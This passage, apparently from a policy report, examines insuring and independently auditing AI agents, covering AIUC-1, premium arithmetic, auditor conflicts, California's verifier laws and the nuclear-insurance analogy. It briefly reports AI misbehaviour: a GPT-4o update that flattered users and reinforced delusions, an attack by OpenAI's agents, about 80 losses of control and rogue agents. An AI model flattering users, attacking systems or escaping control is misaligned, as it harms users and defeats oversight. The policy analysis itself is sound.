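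It is less clear who loses money when a certified agent causes harm. According to TBPN Digest, traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* cites media reports that AIUC itself is not a licensed insurer. If so, AIUC probably resembles its competitor Armilla, which designs and sells policies while two Lloyd's of London syndicates carry the risk. It is unclear how much of a loss AIUC would bear.

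The exclusions are also uncertain. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures in the underlying AI model that a customer rents, including its hallucinations. A policy that covers hallucinations but follows this advice would pay only when the customer's own configuration caused the false statement. Trout and colleagues admit that nobody can tell the two causes apart without good logs.

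### How the cycle should work

The standard lists the safeguards a company must install and the records it must keep. The tests and the audit measure the result, and the insurer uses those measurements to set a price. When a claim comes in, investigators use the records to find out what failed, and AIUC adds a requirement or a test that would have caught it.

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for the price:

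premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a customer-service agent handles 500,000 conversations a year. Based on tests, the insurer expects one costly mistake per 100,000 conversations, at $20,000 each, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, by 1.5 because the agent works in finance, and by 1.25 for the risk that many of its customers have losses at once. The result is $150,000, which becomes a premium of about $167,000 with a 10% profit margin. If a new filter halves the rate of mistakes, the premium falls to about $83,000, so the filter is worth buying if it costs less than the $83,000 a year it saves.

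The rating and the insurance both depend on the same test result, so an error in the tests affects both. If the agent makes twice as many mistakes as the tests suggest, the premium is half what it should be, and the certificate leads customers to trust the agent more than they should.

Insurers can correct such errors only slowly from claims. If each of 50 certified agents has a 1% chance of causing a major loss in a year, there is about a 60% chance that none does. If the true risk is 2%, there is still a 36% chance of a clean year, so insurers can learn very little from one good year. Many failures also never lead to claims, because an agent can keep giving plausible wrong answers without anyone noticing.

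### When the tester also sells the policy

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's several roles create a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly.

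The strength of their reply depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Suppose a certifier earns $60,000 a year in fees and commission from one customer, and strict testing would show that the customer's agent has a 3% chance of causing a $10 million loss that year, an expected loss of $300,000. A certifier that pays half of all claims expects to lose $150,000, so it should turn the customer away. One that pays a tenth expects to lose only $30,000, so it still profits by passing the agent. The certifier breaks even if it pays 20% of claims.

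The insurers behind the policy can stop backing a certifier whose customers cause too many claims. But if they rely on the certifier's own tests, they will learn of the problem only after paying claims. They could test a sample of certified agents themselves to get independent evidence.

Customers and auditors have their own reasons to favour a lenient audit. The customer picks the auditor, and auditors want repeat business. Auditors also need AIUC's approval, which may make them reluctant to criticise its tests. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the customer decides which agent to put forward. An AI-run company could certify its phone-answering agent but not the agent that spends its money.

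Separating these roles would have a drawback. Trout and colleagues note that by some estimates more than 500 firms in Britain sell AI assurance services, and that few if any are accredited by the national accreditation body. Unlike an insurer, these firms don't pay when they wrongly approve a system. That is a good reason to involve insurers in testing, provided they carry a substantial part of the risk.

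### Cover and exclusions in 2026

Most insurance against harm from AI agents still comes from policies that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that this "silent" cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026. The insurer hasn't charged for the risk, and the customer may have to go to court to find out whether the policy applies.

Insurers have started to remove coverage for AI. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have had a standard clause for excluding generative AI from general-liability policies, which cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for the industry, wrote the clause. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion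 but doesn't require it to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed the broadest exclusion, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. This could remove part of an ordinary company's cover, but nearly all of an AI-run company's. For example, if a customer at Andon Market tripped over a box, the insurer could deny the claim if her lawyer merely mentioned that an AI had ordered the box.

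A few insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer and Armilla up to $25 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a product that pays when a system performs worse than agreed, for example by exceeding a maximum error rate. The limits AIUC and Armilla offer are small for the companies that develop the models. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright dispute.

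For a small shop, $50 million would be ample, but the shop can recover little from anyone else. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual-property claims. A company that pays $2,000 a month could therefore recover at most $24,000, however much damage the model did.

On 10 July 2026 Verisk, the parent company of the Insurance Services Office, confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents. This was six days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, although CSIS presents the exclusions as the market's reaction to the summer's incidents. The incidents did add to insurers' worries. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk, said that criminals used to have to pay a team, which limited how many ransomware attacks were worthwhile. If agents do the work for almost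 nothing, criminals can profitably attack small businesses that they used to ignore, and the old premiums for those businesses are too low.

A post-mortem with input from some 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their cyber insurance policies define "user". If the term covers only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. The definition matters most to companies where agents do most of the work.

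### Why one model can cause hundreds of claims at once

One flaw in a common model can produce more claims than an insurer can pay. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, and a change to one provider's model affects many customers at once. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and reversed the update a week later, after users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Security researchers also found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce.

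Such links make insurance expensive even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects 10 claims a year, costing $10 million. If the customers fail independently, $20 million will cover the claims in all but about one year in 600.

Now suppose 400 of the customers use one model. Half of their risk comes from a flaw that has a 0.5% chance of appearing each year and hits all 400 at once. The insurer still expects claims to average $10 million a year, but about once in 200 years it will owe more than $400 million. If each dollar held in reserve costs 8 cents a year, holding $400 million adds $32,000 to each customer's premium, compared with $1,600 for holding $20 million. Either amount is on top of the $10,000 per customer for expected claims.

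This is why insurers keep coverage limits low and want to exclude failures of the underlying model. The exclusion makes policies affordable, but it leaves customers uncovered for the failures they can do least to prevent.

The danger is smaller because providers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, many developers keep a second provider in reserve, and companies usually patch flaws fast. Trout and colleagues write that attacks that could disable agents everywhere have so far appeared only as demonstrations. But a widely used standard could increase the danger. If AIUC-1's tests miss a kind of attack, every certified agent may have the same weakness, whichever model it uses.

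### Do insurers make companies safer?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of a regulator's work, sometimes better than the government. An insurer can inspect customers, charge careless ones more, demand precautions and refuse to pay when a customer ignored them. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disagreed in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They argued that measuring each customer's care costs money, that competitors can copy a method that works, and that an insurer can make good profits from a dangerous industry as long as premiums exceed claims.

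Scholars now have the same dispute about AI. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect that liability insurers won't price AI risks in a way that makes companies safer. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that insurance can help where companies already have too little reason to be careful. He argues that this is true of AI developers, because they are racing each other and a large enough disaster would leave them unable to pay the damages they owed. Trout wrote the paper as a research fellow at AIUC, though he completed the underlying research before he joined and AIUC didn't fund it.

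Trout's best point is that even an insurer that can't see how careful a company is can charge it according to how much it uses AI. Shavell showed that judgment-proof companies do too much of a risky activity. A premium that rises with use would restrain them, but only if they have to buy the insurance. ElevenLabs had a commercial reason to buy it, since its business customers want reassurance. An AI-run company with few assets that sells to passers-by has much less reason, unless a law, a landlord or a bank requires it.

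Most of the evidence comes from cyber insurance, and it favours the sceptics. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues read 235 policies that insurers had filed with regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California. Some insurers charged a flat rate, others based the price on the customer's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones adjusted it for specific security practices. Romanosky is now a co-author of the AIUC-led report.

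Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers managing the response to a breach often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and restrict who may see the findings, so that victims can't use them in court. Insurers often supply these lawyers. Trout accepts that this happens and stops companies from learning. AIUC's cycle depends on using claims to improve the standard, so it would fail if AI insurers handled incidents this way.

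Cyber insurers did eventually agree to demand some basic precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think that doing so earlier could have blunted the surge in ransomware that sent premiums up sharply in 2020 and 2021. They also report that insurance covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach at an insured company. For all cyber losses, they estimate between 1% and 10%. (Their figure for the losses themselves, tens of trillions of dollars, can't be right if insurers collect $16 billion in premiums and cover even 1%.)

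By contrast, American anaesthetists and their insurers have pooled information from malpractice claims for decades and used it to write safety guidelines. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed them. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment in the same period accounts for some of the improvement.

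None of this evidence compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones, which would be the best way to settle the question. Still, one difference that matters for AI is that the anaesthetists' insurers shared their claims data and acted on it, while cyber insurers mostly kept theirs private until several large ones formed a data-sharing company in 2021.

### Eight parts that insurers would need

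*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report with a co-author from the research organisation GovAI, sets out how AI insurers could avoid repeating that history. It describes an "insurance stack" of eight components and predicts that large businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry builds those components.

| Component | What an insurer can do alone | What it needs from others |
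|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Study its own claims | Claims and near misses from the whole market |
| Modelling of linked losses | Count its customers on each model | Data on the market's exposure; shared defences |
| Standards | Write one, as AIUC did | Wide adoption and accredited auditors |
| Contract wording | Draft its own policy | Common definitions that courts learn to interpret |
| Choosing customers | Question, audit and test applicants | A common scale for rating agents |
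| Pricing | Set its own premium | Loss data and records of AI use |
| Monitoring | Retest customers during the year | Usage data from model and cloud providers |
| Claims handling | Investigate and pay | Logs that show which system failed |

The first two components are the hardest for an insurer to supply alone. Suppose research that costs $5 million would save all insurers together $20 million in claims. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $2 million, so it won't pay for the research, although the industry would gain $15 million. The same problem applies to emergency systems that could isolate misbehaving agents across many companies, since every insurer would benefit whether or not it had paid.

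American law already lets insurers pool claims data. Trout and colleagues blame competition for insurers' reluctance to do so, but argue that private data will quickly lose its value anyway because the technology changes within months. They also want governments to make companies disclose severe incidents, since appeals to goodwill won't persuade developers to publish embarrassing ones. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will make AI safer, but they also want regulators to require standardised incident reports.

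The whole industry would rely on the same database, standard and rating scale, so insurers would still need to do some of their own testing, even though sharing is meant to spare them that expense. The report gives this drawback little attention.

### Licensed verifiers and a federal backstop

In his CSIS paper, Gregory Allen says he thinks the main obstacle is that insurers can't see how their customers use AI. He recommends that the federal government first build an incident database, with voluntary reports of ordinary failures and compulsory reports of severe ones. He then wants state and federal officials to agree on how broad AI exclusions may be. He also recommends licences for verifiers and a federal guarantee against catastrophic losses.

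The licensing proposal comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that also paid for Allen's research. The government would decide what outcomes an AI system must achieve, and a licensed verifier, independent of the companies it checks, would design and run the technical tests. A company that passed would gain a defined legal advantage in lawsuits against it. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot program of this kind.

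The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, and would look for lenient ones. Allen answers that verifiers would need a public licence and that their staff couldn't own shares in, or work for, the companies they check. Those rules would help, but developers would still be paying the verifiers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, and that didn't make them strict. The ban on shares and employment, as Allen describes it, also wouldn't stop a verifier from selling insurance to a company it had just approved.

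Allen adds that an insurer using a verifier's report still has its own money at risk. This helps only if the insurer checks the report instead of accepting it to save the cost of an inspection.

The federal guarantee would cover disasters too large for private insurers, such as a flaw in one model that harms thousands of companies. Allen prefers a layered design modelled on nuclear liability insurance. He cites rough figures from Trout and colleagues, in which private insurers would pay the first $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions would cover losses beyond that. If the fund held $20 billion and a disaster cost $30 billion, the government would pay the last $9.5 billion.

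Allen wants Congress to prepare this guarantee now but put it into effect only after the database has produced enough information to set the amounts. He argues that if private insurance develops well, the guarantee will never pay out and will cost nothing. But a guarantee can make companies and insurers less careful even if it never pays out, and Allen cites evidence that the federal terrorism-insurance programme had this effect. Using private and industry money before federal money reduces this problem, but it gives nobody a reason to prevent the part of a loss above $20.5 billion.

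Congress would also have to define the disaster in advance. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the company's loss of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

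## California's laws on independent AI verifiers

California has already enacted part of what Allen proposes for verifiers. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher status, the "independent verification organization" (IVO), for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Fathom, the nonprofit behind the licensing proposal that Allen adopted, was also the source of SB 813, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

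Neither law requires an AI company to undergo an audit, despite the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Both still allow companies to assess themselves, although Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told reporters that the state can't expect industry to "simply grade its own homework".

### Who may become a verifier and who pays

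AB 1405, as signed, forbids anyone to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An organisation that only tests whether a model could help build a weapon may therefore not need to register.

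An auditor can register without passing a test. It supplies contact details, a list of any accreditations, a description of its services and an account of its methods. The law requires it to use competent staff, but the agency would probably learn of incompetence only if somebody complained.

IVO status should be harder to get. Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has qualified staff and is independent of the companies it checks. The agency still has to write the detailed criteria.

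| | Registered AI auditor (AB 1405) | IVO (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Any person or organisation that supplies the required information | An AI auditor with expertise in assessing AI risks |
| Who approves and removes it | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Who pays it | Usually the audited company | Usually the assessed company, at market rates that can't depend on the result |
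| What it must disclose | Its services, accreditations and methods, on a public website | Its methods and any changes in its funding, in a yearly report to the agency and the Legislature |
| Who must receive its findings | The audited company | The law names nobody |

Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) brought the agency's deadlines forward. The agency must publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and set up the register by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

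An auditor may not check its own work or audit a company if a financial or business interest would likely impair its judgement. AIUC might fail the second condition because it both tests and insures agents. An auditor's employees may not discuss taking a job at the company during an audit, but they can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months.

The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the violation or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are an exception, because their own professional board investigates them.

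The audit report must describe each deficiency and any evidence the auditor couldn't obtain. These details would be useful to an insurer or a licensing office, but the law gives neither a right to see the report, so a company could commission three audits and show its insurer only the best one.

The register may also be expensive. The agency expected an earlier version to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. That would keep out small firms and leave companies with fewer verifiers to choose from.

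### The lawsuit protection that disappeared

Early drafts of SB 813 offered developers much more legal protection. Private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified AI models and applications. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that if a certified product injured someone or damaged property, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "powerful affirmative defense".

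The signed law dropped that protection and says only that an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts might count the audit in the company's favour, but says the meaning is unclear. An audit could also help the victim if it found a fault that the company then ignored.

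Companies also cannot earn a certificate. The state approves the verifier and must publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any AI system.

Dropping the presumption gave developers less reason to get an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient one. Suppose certification would save a developer $5 million a year in expected damages. The developer would pay $1 million for an audit, and would prefer the verifier most certain to certify it. An audit that courts merely take into account is worth less to the developer, so verifiers have less to gain by being lenient.

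### Regulatory markets and Ball's proposal

The idea of licensing private regulators for AI goes back to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which builds on their 2019 paper, they argue that legislatures and public agencies lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while industry self-regulation isn't accountable to the public. They propose that government choose the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company covered by the scheme would have to buy a licensed regulator's services.

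For delivery robots, for example, a government might set a maximum number of injuries per million trips. One private regulator might inspect the robots' software, while another might monitor the robots remotely. The regulators would compete to meet the target at the lowest cost, and the government would withdraw a regulator's licence if the companies it oversaw injured too many people.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House, proposed a voluntary arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them. A developer that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. The government could revoke a private body's licence if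 it ignored violations.

Hadfield and Clark would therefore require companies by law to participate, while Ball would reward them for participating. Ball also leaves the standards largely to the private bodies, whereas Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark's approach preserves victims' right to sue, which matters because lawsuits can reveal failures that a verifier missed. Ball's approach is easier to enact because developers have a reason to support it.

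SB 813 began close to Ball's proposal, but its final version had neither the reward nor the duty. California may now move towards Hadfield and Clark's version. Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on recommendations that Newsom announced on 18 November, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that licensed verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings. If the Legislature agrees, that would close the largest gap in the September laws.

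Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A developer there can't avoid bad findings by skipping the audit. California regulates auditors through AB 1405, but its register would probably not cover an audit carried out only for Illinois, because auditors report which California laws they audit under.

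### Judging verifiers when disasters are rare

A government that lacks the expertise to judge AI systems will also struggle to judge a verifier's methods. Hadfield and Clark propose judging verifiers by their results, which works well for frequent harms such as minor traffic injuries. Severe harms are too rare for this, so a year without any is weak evidence about a verifier, just as it is about an insured agent.

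Waiting longer also gives careful verifiers more time to have a disaster. Suppose a careful verifier and a lax one each oversee 20 companies. Each of the careful verifier's companies has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and each of the lax one's has a 3% chance. Over five years, the lax verifier has about a 95% chance of at least one disaster, but the careful one has a 63% chance. A government that revoked licences after a single disaster would therefore often punish careful verifiers.

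The problem is worse for the most advanced models because so few companies build them. A lax verifier with four such clients would have a 54% chance of going five years without a disaster. By then, developers would have replaced the approved models several times.

Smaller failures provide evidence sooner. OpenAI's 80-odd reported losses of control are better evidence about its safeguards than the absence of a catastrophe. The November recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. But developers file these reports themselves, so if the state judges verifiers by them, a developer that hides its failures also makes its verifier look good.

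### Competition for the companies being judged

Verifiers can compete for customers by finding cheaper and better tests, as Hadfield and Clark hope, or by passing more companies. Car owners in New York state have also been able to choose who tests their cars' emissions. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million of these tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Testing stations with more local competitors passed cars at a higher rate and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

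AI verifiers depend on developers for access as well as money. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reports. In November OpenAI chose METR and three other organisations to examine its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four organisations have unusually deep access, but OpenAI could decline to renew it.

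The best evidence for a remedy comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the old system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

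Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone, because the other changes were introduced at the same time. Measuring smoke is also easier than assessing an AI system, where competent verifiers may disagree in good faith.

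California's panel recommended that the state consider assigning verifiers itself. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Either change would weaken the market in Hadfield and Clark's proposal, since verifiers could no longer win customers by offering a better service, though they could still compete for the right to receive assignments.

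Spot checks let the company choose its verifier but allow the state to repeat part of the work. American regulators inspect the auditors of listed companies this way, including foreign auditors, though some countries have refused to let the inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) found that foreign auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than those the inspectors couldn't reach. This suggests that even the possibility of a check makes auditors stricter. To check AI verifiers, the state would need people able to repeat their tests, which is the expertise it was relying on verifiers to provide.

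How the state rewards verifiers also matters. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han model a regulatory market mathematically. Paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe companies can backfire, because companies adapt to how closely the regulators look and the regulators lose their reason to improve. Paying them unless they miss something they should have caught works better in the model, but this again requires someone who can discover what they missed.

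Victims could discover some of it if they could sue a careless verifier. Auditors appear to respond to the threat of lawsuits. When American companies first sell shares to the public, their auditors face a greater risk of being sued than they do for later annual accounts. Ramgopal Venkataraman, Joseph Weber and Michael Willenborg found in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (2008) that the accounts were more cautious and the audit fees higher when the risk was greater.

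But holding a verifier liable can take a long time. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. France withdrew the implants in 2010, and a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021. A small AI verifier might be unable to pay damages by then, so liability would need to be backed by insurance or a bond. Neither California law requires verifiers to have insurance or a bond.

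Losing its licence would hurt a verifier sooner. Suppose it has ten clients, each worth $300,000 a year in profit, and one will leave if the verifier reports a serious fault. If the agency rechecks a fifth of audits and always removes verifiers it catches hiding faults, hiding this one saves $300,000 in the first year but has an expected cost of $600,000. If the verifier thinks the agency would remove it only a quarter of the time after catching it, the expected cost falls to $150,000, which is less than the verifier saves by hiding the fault.

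The agency may hesitate to act against a verifier if few others exist. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was convicted in the Enron scandal in 2002, it stopped auditing listed companies, which left four large firms to do most of those audits. In 2005, American prosecutors settled with one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another large firm. An AI verifier with rare technical skills could be just as hard to replace.

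### What would have to change for AI-run companies

Both California laws concern AI systems and the people who audit them. Neither imposes a duty on a company for being run by agents. Andon Labs could hire an IVO to assess Luna, but an assessment of Luna's risks wouldn't necessarily show whether the shop could pay its rent or who would be responsible for its contracts.

An audit could still check whether such companies comply with SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September. The law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). A covered audit of Andon Market could check whether the people who carried out Luna's recommendation to dismiss a clerk had really examined it.

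To cover AI-run companies, the Legislature would first have to require audits of them. SB 1119 already requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, so the Legislature can require audits based on how a business uses AI as well as on model development. The audit would also have to cover the company itself: what its agents may spend and sign, whether a person can stop them, what the company owes, and whether its logs are complete. The company would need a new check whenever it changed the model or gave the agents new powers. The findings would have to go to someone who could act on them, such as a licensing office or an insurer.

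Many AI-run companies, such as a shop with $60,000 left, couldn't afford the kind of examination that OpenAI receives. The state could instead collect $500 a year from each of 1,000 AI-run companies and spend the $500,000 on 50 inspections at $10,000 each. Each company would have a 5% chance of being inspected each year, by a verifier it hadn't chosen or paid directly. Nobody has yet shown that a $10,000 inspection would be useful.

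## Nuclear power in the United States: licence, shared insurance and peer ratings

A company that runs a nuclear plant can afford far more than a $10,000 inspection. The federal regulator keeps inspectors at every operating plant in the United States. The companies also inspect one another's plants, partly because they would all have to help pay for a large accident at any one of them.

### Four layers and who runs them

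| Layer | Who runs it | What it decides or pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency | Whether a reactor may run |
| Liability cover under the Price-Anderson Act | Private insurers for the first policy, then all the operators together | Harm to the public |
| Property cover | Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the operators own | Damage to the plant, decontamination and power interruptions |
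| Peer rating | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the operators fund | A confidential grade from 1 (best) to 5 |

The operators founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The best public description of how it works comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. A team of about 20 people, some permanent staff and the rest on loan from other nuclear companies, inspected each site every two years. They spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent and two weeks at the plant.

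Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operating companies and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

INPO pays industry-level salaries and borrows staff from the industry, so its inspectors understand the plants they inspect. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has objected that INPO gets its money from the companies it judges, and has criticised some of its inspections as too trusting.

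### What Price-Anderson pays

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor owners responsible for all nuclear damage to the public and also limits how much they have to pay. After a severe release of radiation, they must give up most of their legal defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) works out the limit for one accident at a large reactor:

| Step | Amount |
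|---|---|
| First policy, for the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Later payment for each reactor in the scheme | up to $158 million |
| Later payments for all 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Total | $15.5 billion |
| Total with a 5% surcharge on the later payments | $16.3 billion |

A pool of private insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the first policy. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. The later payment, known as a retrospective premium, costs nothing until an accident does more than $500 million of damage. The operator of each reactor then owes an equal share of the excess, wherever the accident happened. A $3 billion accident would leave $2.5 billion to divide among 95 reactors, or about $26 million each.

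No American accident has required the later payments. The insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, including living expenses for families who had left their homes.

If damages exceeded the total, Congress would decide whether to provide more money, and the Act doesn't say where that money would come from. Victims of a very large accident might also wait a long time for what the operators owe, because no operator has to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. Collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take seven annual payments.

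### Why operators watch one another

The later payments give an operator a weak reason to be careful at its own plant, but also a reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants. In a $15.5 billion disaster, a company with one reactor would pay $158 million of the public's losses, or about 1%, even if it caused the accident, in which case it would also lose its reactor. The owners of the other 94 reactors would pay almost all the rest.

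Suppose a badly run plant with one reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of such a disaster, and peer inspections would halve that chance. The inspections would save the other owners, on average, a total of about $740,000 a year. A company with 20 reactors would get $158,000 of that saving, but a company with one would get only $7,900 and so would never send inspectors of its own. INPO solves this problem by charging each company according to how many reactors it owns.

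But INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to about $1.5 million for each of the 66 sites, twice what the other owners save in the example. A higher chance of disaster would justify the cost, but it's hard to believe that the later payments are the whole explanation.

Devanney argues in a blog post that operators founded INPO mainly because they realised after Three Mile Island that Price-Anderson had made them one another's insurers, a "suicide pact". The timing fits, but the amounts fit less well. In 1979 the payment due after an accident was only $5 million per reactor, and Congress didn't raise it to $63 million until 1988. Operators had more to fear from voters and regulators, who might not have tolerated another accident at any plant. Joseph Rees emphasised this shared fate in his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

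So mutual liability can support mutual monitoring, but the American case doesn't show that it would have been enough on its own.

### How the layers connect

INPO's grades affect what operators pay for insurance, because NEIL charges the best-rated sites less. NEIL's staff may visit INPO's office at least once a year to read the grades, but they can't take copies. NEIL also expects every customer to be an active member of INPO. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight. By 2011 no company had tried this, and the oil-spill commission thought NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did.

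This threat is serious because NRC rules require licensed operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site. The insurance pays for stabilising and cleaning up the reactor after an accident, and only NEIL sells it. No law requires an operator to join INPO, but one that left could lose its insurance and then be in breach of the NRC's rules.

The regulator, the NRC, sees less of INPO's work than the insurer does. INPO doesn't give the NRC the plants' grades, but the two meet four times a year to discuss trends, and INPO notifies the NRC if it finds serious problems at a particular plant. The secrecy is meant to make operators frank with their inspectors, but it also prevents a plant's neighbours from finding out its grade.

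At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the rating and the licence worked together. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep at work. They sent letters and returned for more inspections, but management didn't do enough, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years, but after the shutdown INPO's criticism made it harder for the same managers to get approval to restart the plant.

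Such orders are rare. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, Peach Bottom was the only operating plant the NRC had ordered to shut down in its first 28 years.

The insurers are also linked, because American Nuclear Insurers, whose members cover harm to the public, runs a pool that reinsures NEIL's property risks. One bad accident could therefore cost some insurers money twice. Because NEIL is the only seller, the whole industry depends on its finances, much as West Virginia's mines came to depend on Indemnity National. NEIL looks much sounder, though. In June 2026 AM Best, which rates insurers, affirmed NEIL's A rating and put its balance sheet in the strongest category.

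### Safety after 1979
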